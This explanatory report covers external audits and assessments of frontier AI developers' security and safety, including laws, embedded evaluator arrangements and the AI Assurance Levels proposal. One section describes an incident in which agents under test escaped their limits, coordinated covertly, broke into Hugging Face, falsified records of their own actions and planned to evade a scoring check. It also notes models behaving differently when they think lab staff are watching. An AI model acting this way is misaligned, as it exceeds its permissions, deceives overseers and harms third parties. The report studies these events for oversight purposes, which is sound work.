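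In its policy, Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" public outside review of its risk reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, can demand an outside review. It did not demand one for the August 2026 report, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to do so next time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic redacted an incident from the report after its own model, Claude, had judged the incident important and publishable in some form. Claude's assessment is no substitute for an outside review.

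For Google DeepMind, the clearest example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Google took part. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw *chains of thought* (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), and shared non-public information about how it uses and monitors AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public details could appear in the public report.

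The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also compares Google DeepMind with its rivals. Its reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades help readers compare companies' practices, but they are not tests of any company's controls.

OpenAI now has the most outside reviews under way. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations whose staff will work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

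| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and some staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Snapshots of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
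| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform |

None of the four is examining whether someone could steal the model weights. A second METR assessment, which OpenAI has agreed to in outline, comes closest. It would test the monitors meant to catch misbehaving models, and those monitors become a security control once an AI agent can attack the company's own systems.

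Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in some detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, supplies the devices and must approve the staff. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full text.

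Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

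These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx argues that employees tell an assessor what it has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

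The access matters because problems can arise well before a model is finished. OpenAI and others have long let outsiders test models before release. OpenAI has given some testers versions without safety measures and shown others the raw chains of thought. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development. Its main example is the Hugging Face break-in.

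### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their intended limits and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August.

Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Under its standard policy, METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The two sides agreed on seven questions in advance, one of them at OpenAI's request. METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

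The investigators started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and interviews with nine researchers. To check for missing agents, which they could not have done with only the first batch, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

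On this evidence, METR could establish much of what the agents did. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how they would be scored on the test.

Some of the evidence was suspect because, in at least 96 transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler falsification. The investigators also could not query the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

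The investigators could not read all the transcripts by hand in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. The model made mistakes, some of which they didn't catch for a while. It had also powered some of the attacking agents, so the investigators were relying on a subject of the investigation to analyse the evidence. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them.

The larger gaps came from the agreed scope, which excluded:

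- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the agents got into the systems they attacked
- earlier incidents during training, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate

A security assessor would normally start with these questions. A customer who wants to know whether OpenAI has fixed the weaknesses still has to rely on OpenAI. METR neither saw OpenAI's own report in advance nor checked it. OpenAI has since voluntarily disclosed more. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company revealed six more cases and set up an internal process for reporting such problems.

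OpenAI's redactions limited what readers could see. METR quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in its private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that, apart from the exceptions it marks in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check that statement, but it gives them an outsider's view of the cuts, which they wouldn't get if OpenAI had edited the report alone.

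METR also admits to a pressure unrelated to fees. It worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in next time, and this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR would have had less to fear if the law had required OpenAI to admit investigators. One reader, commenting on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes.

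### What the law requires

California, New York and the EU all require large frontier developers to disclose some information about their security. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien et al.) lists the California and New York laws among the main legal frameworks for reporting risks from models that a company uses internally.

| Rules | What the developer discloses | Who receives it | Outside verification |
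|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | The public gets the first two, and the state's Office of Emergency Services gets the others | Optional, but the developer must describe any it uses |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, from January 2027 | Similar to California, with incident reports due within 72 hours | The public and a new state office | Optional, but the developer must describe any it uses |
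| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A safety and security framework and a report on each of the riskiest models | The EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | Expected for tests of the riskiest models, with exceptions |

SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they secure unreleased model weights against theft or tampering, including by their own staff. They may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. They must normally report a serious incident within 15 days.

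The law also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. No outside party has to test the framework, just as none has to test a defence contractor's self-reported score, but in both cases lying can bring financial penalties. The deterrent is weaker than under the False Claims Act because $1 million is a small sum for a company with the $500 million in annual revenue that brings it under these rules.

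The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to protect the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and a developer that doesn't sign it must satisfy the AI Office by other means. Under the code, both the developer's own staff and outside evaluators should test a model. The main exceptions to outside testing are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or when the developer looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any.

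The code calls for companies to test their security measures through reviews and simulated attacks, with outside reviewers at least where their own expertise falls short. METR (2025) published a template for frameworks under the code, with separate sections on security mitigations and independent external assessors. A developer could complete both sections even if its external assessors only tested how the model behaves.

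Developers tend to address several laws in one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both SB 53 and the EU rules, and draws on ISO/IEC 42001 among other standards. It applies to OpenAI's released models and some internal ones. Covering internal models matters because a model can be most exposed before it is announced. Maheshwari and colleagues note that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model, which has advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

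So none of the three places requires a developer to hire an outside firm to audit the protection of its weights. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it. Another state or country may since have gone further, but the three developers' published frameworks are written mainly to meet the laws in these three places. The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so the EU can send in an assessor that the developer didn't choose.

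### Voluntary commitments in the US

The US government also sees some models before the public does. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

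The government could be the most independent assessor because it doesn't depend on a developer's fee or invitation. But in early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose how the framework works, so the public can't tell what the government tests or whether it looks at weight security. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* had already criticised official testing in April. If a vendor told Tarnbrook's insurer that the government had examined its model, the insurer would have no report to read.

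A separate agreement, the White House accord of 29 September 2026, includes independent audits among its main commitments. Its six signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that US oversight of these companies remains self-regulatory.

In early December the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to check. The companies also aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the end of January, but they have set no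 date for finishing the audits.

The accord also sets no qualifications for assessors, test of their independence or rules on conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but OpenAI's case supports the point. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Those may be valuable studies of model behaviour, but a reader who hears that OpenAI "has an external auditor" could easily assume that someone has tested its security.

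### Should the details stay private?

Developers argue that published detail helps attackers, and for some details they are clearly right. Suppose Anthropic revealed that its network raises an alarm when data leaves at more than two megabytes a second. A thief could then copy a one-terabyte file at one megabyte a second and finish in about 12 days without triggering the alarm.

The Hugging Face case also offers some evidence that agents can use public information to look for a way around a control. METR found that the agents had read a published paper about the test and planned their cheating around how they thought the test scored them. They were wrong about the scoring, because OpenAI had not switched on the check they were trying to evade.

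Developers also keep information secret for commercial reasons. METR attributes many of the cuts in its report to intellectual property, including the limit on quotations from the agents' reasoning. A developer may have a fair reason to keep such things from rivals, but publishing them would not necessarily help a thief. When a report describes a cut only as "confidential", readers can't tell whether it was made for security or commercial reasons.

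Critics reply that a developer can protect the details and still show that someone has checked them. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limitations and material findings, none of which requires a detailed description of the defences. For instance, an assessor could report that it tried five times to move a file the size of the weights out of the network, and that staff stopped each attempt within an hour. That would give customers evidence without revealing what triggered the alarm. If staff had missed an attempt, the assessor could delay publication until the developer had fixed the problem.

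Someone who can act on the full findings would still have to read them. Transluce's unredacted report goes to a board committee, which can challenge management but is part of the same organisation. A regulator would be more independent, and the Defense Department already receives the full results of its contractors' outside assessments. OpenAI has moved some way towards this position. In October 2026, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to require frontier developers to secure their systems, and to strengthen public institutions so they can support independent assessments.

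## AI Assurance Levels: a proposal for deeper audits

When a developer keeps its security details private, everyone else depends on whoever has seen them, and some reviewers see far more than others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an auditor checked directly and how much they took on trust.

The paper came out in January 2026 with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit that wants every frontier AI developer to undergo outside audits. Its cofounder, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI.

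### What counts as a frontier AI audit

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as work in which an outside party verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both activities depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. The definition therefore excludes researchers who test a public chatbot and a developer's own internal audit team.

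The proposal covers developers whose models are at most a year behind the best and who keep their weights private. It would not cover Tarnbrook, which only builds on such models. But the paper argues that an audit of a company like Tarnbrook can be fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on.

Besides security, these audits would cover deliberate misuse, AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

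Under the proposal, auditors would assess the whole company, because a finding can be right about one product and misleading about the developer. A developer may protect its public service well but leave the machines that store its model weights exposed. It may also use a riskier model internally than the one the auditor tested, or give the tested model a new tool the week after the audit.

To avoid such mistakes, the auditor has to look at the developer's AI systems, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware matters partly because even an undisclosed large training run uses a lot of chips.

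### The four levels

| Level | Time | Rough cost | What the auditor takes on trust | When the authors thought it feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company states | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | That the areas sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026 |
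| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

The authors describe the cost figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

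An assurance level measures confidence in a finding, not the strength of the company's security, so auditors working at AAL-4 could conclude with great confidence that a company's defences are poor. By contrast, RAND's SL4, which Anthropic names in its policy, describes how capable an attacker the defences should be able to stop.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its model weights are protected against theft by organised criminals. The auditor would first need to make this claim more precise, because a gang that sends fake emails is easier to stop than one that can also bribe an engineer. Suppose the developer also lists 20 places where it stores the weights, and that one of them, a server a research team set up for an experiment, has weak access controls. The example is invented, but the methods at each level follow the paper.

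At **AAL-1**, the auditor studies one AI system, can send requests to several versions of the model, and sees a limited set of documents. This access is enough to test whether the model will help with a cyberattack, but it reveals almost nothing about who could copy the weights. To assess that risk, the auditor reads the security policy and interviews key staff. If the policy states that all 20 places have strict controls, the auditor largely has to accept that claim. The report could conclude only that the auditor found no glaring gap in the documents. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields wouldn't count this as an audit.

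**AAL-2.** The auditor now relies mainly on direct evidence. The company provides partial access to the inside of its systems, samples of its logs, records of past incidents, and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor might inspect five of the 20 places, compare the accounts that can open the weights with the staff list, and hire penetration testers to act as the criminals. An auditor who picked the five places at random would still have a 75% chance of missing the weak server. The report would support the claim for the places inspected, and for the others only if they were similar.

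An AAL-2 audit should catch carelessness but may not catch fraud. Minutes of a board meeting that never happened, like those at issue in the Delve case, could easily pass an AAL-1 audit. An AAL-2 auditor might discover the fraud by interviewing someone who supposedly attended, but could still miss it if that person had rehearsed the lie well.

At **AAL-3**, everything the company does is in scope, and the auditors have full access to its models and to internal messages about safety and security. They could inspect all 20 places and would find the weak server. Automated monitoring would alert them if someone weakened a control or made another copy. The certificate would lose its status after an important change. An insider who had tampered with the monitoring could still hide a 21st copy.

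At **AAL-4**, the auditors allow for the possibility that the company is trying to deceive them, so they look for a 21st copy that it hasn't disclosed. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced visits, check tamper-evident logs, and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. They also offer rewards to employees who report a theft. The proposal compares this to verifying an arms control treaty, and suggests it might one day be needed to verify an agreement on AI safety between the US and China. Even AAL-4 couldn't rule out a completely new method of evasion.

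AAL-2 would probably give a customer worried about criminals most of the benefit, because a company is more likely to neglect a server than to conspire to hide one. A government that suspects a rival of cheating would need AAL-4.

### Why the authors start with the lower levels

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI. Auditors can already carry out audits at this level, and the paper cites METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks as one of the first examples.

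The near-term goal for the most advanced developers is AAL-2. A company might count as "most advanced" if, in the past year, it produced a system that was within three months of the state of the art. The case for stricter audits of these companies is that their systems are the newest and least understood, so a mistaken audit could do more harm. AAL-2 mainly requires standard methods and agreed ways to protect company secrets. The proposal describes AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing, because three technical problems remained.

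Completeness is hard to verify because auditors can't easily tell what a company has failed to show them. *Compute accounting* could help by comparing the computing power a company owns with its records of how it used it. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which gives it 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month, and its records account for 2.7 million. The missing 300,000 chip-days are equivalent to 10,000 chips running all month, so the auditor would ask whether the company had trained a model it hadn't disclosed.

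Compute accounting is much less useful against theft of model weights, because copying a file takes hardly any computing power. The paper gives the example of someone carrying the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The proposed rewards for whistleblowers may be more useful against theft than any of the new technology.

A company can also disable a safeguard moments after an auditor has checked it. One suggested remedy is a one-way data link that continuously sends out a small, agreed signal, such as whether a data centre is still running the audited model. Nobody could use the link to send commands back in.

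The third is that auditors often most want to see the evidence a company most needs to protect. A *zero-knowledge proof* would let a developer prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, but current methods need too much computing power to be practical at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a different approach, running tests inside sealed hardware where neither side can see the other's secrets, but only on small systems outside commercial use.

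### Who would see the findings

Each report would state the scope and anything left out of it, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and any recommended fixes. Different readers would get different versions:

- The company's board and the executives concerned would receive the full report, and in some cases so would regulators.
- Other employees and relevant government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version.
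- The public would receive a standard summary of the scope, level and conclusions, with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair.

In the weights example, the board would learn which server had weak controls and how the testers got in. The public might learn that the auditor inspected five of 20 storage sites, found one serious weakness and confirmed the repair.

If the auditor and the audited company disagreed about a redaction, an arbitrator would decide. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided which non-public details to remove. The audited company could correct factual errors in a draft report, and the auditor would keep a record of its objections. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the missing evidence is unfavourable, as financial auditors do.

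The auditor's staff could work on the developer's premises or on laptops it supplies, and only a few of them would see the most sensitive material. Legal penalties would back up their confidentiality agreements. The auditor would also keep its test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model to pass the tests.

### Who would pay, and who pays AVERI

Under the proposal, lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. Payment could not depend on the audit's result. Auditing firms would keep audits separate from consulting, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits.

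Audit firms should also avoid depending heavily on one client. Other fields often limit a single client's share to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. With a 10% limit, a firm that charged $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would need at least $10 million in annual fees. A firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least ten clients, and there may not be that many. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

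Even with these rules, an auditor may go easy on a company to be hired again. At AAL-3, therefore, someone other than the company must pay for the audit. Insurers could pay, a regulator could run a shared fund, or the industry could pay a levy. The proposal leaves the choice open but calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Evidence on such arrangements is limited, though researchers have tested one in an experiment.

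AVERI has several funders with an interest in the subject. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists foundations, individual donors, current and former employees of frontier AI companies, and AIUC. No single donor provides most of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered credits for using their models. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, a news summary, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards its target of $13 million, the amount that would pay for 14 staff for two years.

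AVERI doesn't plan to become a large auditor, so these ties matter mainly for the rules it promotes. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or AIUC, which could gain work if developers adopted the proposal. If AVERI audited a company that had offered it credits, following its own advice would mean disclosing the offer.

### What has happened since January

AVERI announced plans for pilot audits at its launch but does not appear to have published any results from them. The clearest progress has come from developers. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

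One of the paper's low-tech solutions for continuous monitoring is to place staff inside a company, as supervisors are in large banks and nuclear plants. But close access alone doesn't amount to a high assurance level. Apollo's four months at OpenAI, for example, match the length of an AAL-2 audit but cover a narrow set of questions about model behaviour, while AAL-2 requires a broader look at the company.

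Illinois has gone further than California, New York and the EU. In July it became the first US state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the act. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins. Since the act is modelled closely on California's, auditors may have to check what developers claim about protecting their model weights.

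Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes similar rules, under which frontier developers would hire at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of their risk reports. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also wants a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. That would address a weakness of most schemes in which the vendor picks its own assessor.

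### Objections

**There are too few auditors.** By the paper's estimate, probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI at the end of 2025. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it has no expert in (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

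Brundage and colleagues reply that a lead auditor can bring in specialists from other firms, and that academics could train as auditors. They also want a programme to accredit auditors, so that growth doesn't lower standards. The shortage may be less severe for ordinary security work, which already has many penetration testers, but few of them have experience with AI-specific threats.

**Audits cost too much.** The paper's estimates may even be too low. The $400,000 of computing credits that METR used on the Hugging Face break-in would alone fall within the range for an entire AAL-1 audit. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR also had to ask OpenAI to raise its limit on AI use from 40 million to 400 million tokens (small pieces of text) a minute. An auditor can't work quickly if the company it is investigating controls its access to the tools it needs.

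The authors expect automation to reduce some costs, though auditors may need to spend the savings on deeper checks as the risks grow. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that revenue. Small companies would find an audit harder to afford, and the authors accept that some might abandon a product if an audit were required.

**Auditors could leak secrets.** The paper's main safeguards are secure test environments, controlled devices and legal penalties. For the most sensitive information, it also suggests background checks on auditors and dividing the material among several of them. Dividing it reduces what any one person can leak but makes it harder to judge the company as a whole, so the lead auditor has to see enough to do that. Rivals may also worry about sharing an auditor. The paper lists auditors' ability to spread good safety practices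 between companies as an advantage, but a developer might see some of those practices as trade secrets.

**Companies could capture their auditors.** Chiodo warns that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its staff for Friday drinks will find it harder to criticise people who have become friends. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke METR's access. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

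The paper proposes mandatory waiting periods between jobs, public registers of auditors' interests, and an oversight body that can remove an auditor's accreditation. These rules would limit the influence of money and career prospects better than that of friendship, which a register of financial interests wouldn't reveal. They also wouldn't stop a company from ending a voluntary arrangement. Bank supervisors can risk being unpopular because the bank can't dismiss them, and auditors would need similar legal protection.

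**Audits could give false comfort.** Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta, argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The tests may also mislead. Krywko describes a Transluce study in which models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee. The average effect was small, but newer models no longer show in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person.

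Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its level and limits, partly because the public already wrongly expects financial audits to rule out fraud. Labels may not be enough, because "Level 2" already means different things in CMMC and STAR for AI, and a developer with an AAL-1 report could announce only that it had passed an independent audit.

The authors also accept that audits need good standards to measure companies against, and that existing laws contain few. Companies' own claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify. If a developer's policy required only a password on the servers that store its weights, an auditor who checked only for compliance with that policy could truthfully report that the developer had passed.

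## Does outside verification work? Breach figures, an auditor experiment and website seals

An audit gives false comfort if the companies that pass it are no safer than the rest. No published study appears to have tested whether this is true for AI security. The nearest evidence comes from breach and insurance figures for ordinary security certifications, an experiment on pollution auditors in India, and a study of privacy seals on websites.

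### HITRUST's breach figures

According to HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026), 99.62% of HITRUST-certified environments did not report a breach in 2025, up from 99.41% the year before. An environment is whatever a certificate covers, such as Chinstrap's customer website. HITRUST compares the remaining 0.38% with surveys in which 40% or more of companies had a breach, and calls its results "statistically proven".

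HITRUST learns of breaches in three ways. Certified companies must report them under their contracts, assessors must ask about them at the first anniversary of an r2 certificate, and HITRUST searches public sources for breaches that companies haven't reported. About a third of active certificates are e1s or i1s, which have no anniversary check. For those, HITRUST relies on public sources and on the company itself, which may lose its certificate if it reports a breach.

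Some breaches from 2025 had probably not been discovered when HITRUST published the figure in April 2026. HITRUST cites an IBM finding that healthcare breaches take 279 days on average to identify, so a breach that began in October 2025 would typically be discovered in July 2026.

The four surveys come from the UK government, KPMG, the pollster Talker Research and the reinsurer Munich Re. According to HITRUST's own descriptions, they count different things from one another and from what HITRUST counts.

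| Source | Who is counted | What counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HITRUST | Certified environments | A breach inside the environment that HITRUST knows about | 2025 | 0.38% |
| UK government | UK businesses | A breach or an attack | 12 months | 43% |
| KPMG | Companies with revenue above $1 billion | An attack that led to a breach | "Recent" | 40% |
| Talker Research | Companies of US executives and security managers | A data breach | Not stated | 43% |
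| Munich Re | Companies it interviewed | A breach that affected the company | Not stated | 47% |

The UK figure is the easiest to take apart. HITRUST used the 2025 edition, but DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the next edition of the same government survey, covers a period closer to HITRUST's and has the same headline figure. Among UK businesses in the newer edition:

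- 43% identified a breach or attack, and about half of those had only phishing attacks
- about 8% had a breach or attack with any negative outcome
- 3% were victims of a cyber crime other than phishing
- 1% had a ransomware attack

HITRUST's rate is more than 100 times lower than the 43%, but only about eight times lower than the 3%. The small percentages are also less certain than they look. The Office for Statistics Regulation, in its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026), told the government to state the survey's margins of error more plainly. The comparison may also understate HITRUST's advantage, because its clients are probably larger than the average British business, and large UK businesses report far more breaches and attacks than tiny ones (69% against 42%).

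HITRUST's figures also count certified environments, whereas surveys count companies. Suppose a company has 100 certified environments, each with a 0.38% chance of a breach in a year. If breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9962^100, or about 32%. For companies like this, HITRUST would report a breach rate of 0.38%, while a survey would report about 32%. Few companies have close to 100 certificates, and with ten the chance is only about 4%, so the difference in units explains only part of the gap. Surveys also count breaches in systems that no certificate covers. If a thief broke into Tarnbrook's research cluster, a survey would count Tarnbrook as breached, but HITRUST's figures would not.

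HITRUST also states that 0.56% of certified environments reported a breach "over the prior four years". This is almost exactly the average of the four annual rates, so it is probably a yearly figure. If so, an environment that was certified throughout the four years would have had about a 2.2% chance of a breach in that time.

Even if the units and definitions matched perfectly, the figures wouldn't show that certification prevents breaches. A company that pays for a HITRUST assessment probably already has security staff, a budget and customers who ask hard questions about security, so it might have had few breaches anyway. The figures also exclude companies that applied and fell short.

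One of HITRUST's comparisons is fairer, because US law requires healthcare companies to report breaches of patient data whether or not they are certified. HITRUST checked the 50 largest breaches on the government's 2025 list and found that none had happened in a certified environment. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the sector is certified, which HITRUST doesn't say. Even if certified environments were no safer than others, there would be about a 60% chance of finding none among the 50 if they made up 1% of the systems at risk, and about an 8% chance if they made up 5%.

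It also doesn't give the number of environments or breaches used to calculate the annual rates, so readers can't tell whether the improvement since 2024 is real. With 1,000 environments, it would be a fall from about six breaches to four, which could easily be luck.

None of these figures separates AI certificates from the rest, so a few AI vendors could have been badly breached without visibly changing the total.

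HITRUST's marketing mostly leaves out the caveats. Its April press release (HITRUST, 2026) first says that 99.62% of environments "did not report a security breach", then that they "remained breach-free". The page ends with the slogan "The Only Certification Proven to Work". The data are consistent with that slogan, but could also be explained by companies that are already careful being more likely to buy certification.

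### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme for basic security controls, allows a better comparison because insurers have claims data on organisations with and without it. In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security. Her evidence was that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim.

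DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the technology department published on the same day, cites a lower figure, with certified organisations making 80% fewer claims in 2022 than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. Comparing organisations with the same policy removes differences in what the insurance covers, but not in how careful the organisations are. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, fewer than 1% of the organisations eligible for the scheme held a certificate in early 2024, and such a small group could easily be unusual. The evaluators suspected that certified organisations were more security-minded to begin with.

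Most of the evaluation is based on opinions. The evaluators surveyed 606 current and former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never joined. Among users, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But the organisations that had never joined were about as confident in their own grasp of security, which the evaluators attributed to overconfidence. When users were asked whether using the scheme to manage their suppliers had reduced incidents, 8% said they had noticed a reduction and 57% said it was too difficult to judge.

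Many AI vendors hold ISO certificates. In a small group of 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the basic technical controls in Cyber Essentials.

*Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*, published by IASME, which operates the scheme, includes a case with less self-selection. The wealth manager St James's Place required the firms in its partner network to get certified, so careless firms had to take part too. It reports about 80% fewer incidents. But there was no comparison group, and St James's Place may well have made other security changes at the same time.

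At the basic level of Cyber Essentials, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body checks the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an outsider also tests the organisation's systems. The published claims figures don't separate the two levels, and most certificates are at the basic level, so the 92% may mainly reflect the value of having the controls. Insurers could better estimate what outside testing adds by comparing claims at the two levels among organisations of similar size and type.

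### An experiment on who pays the auditor

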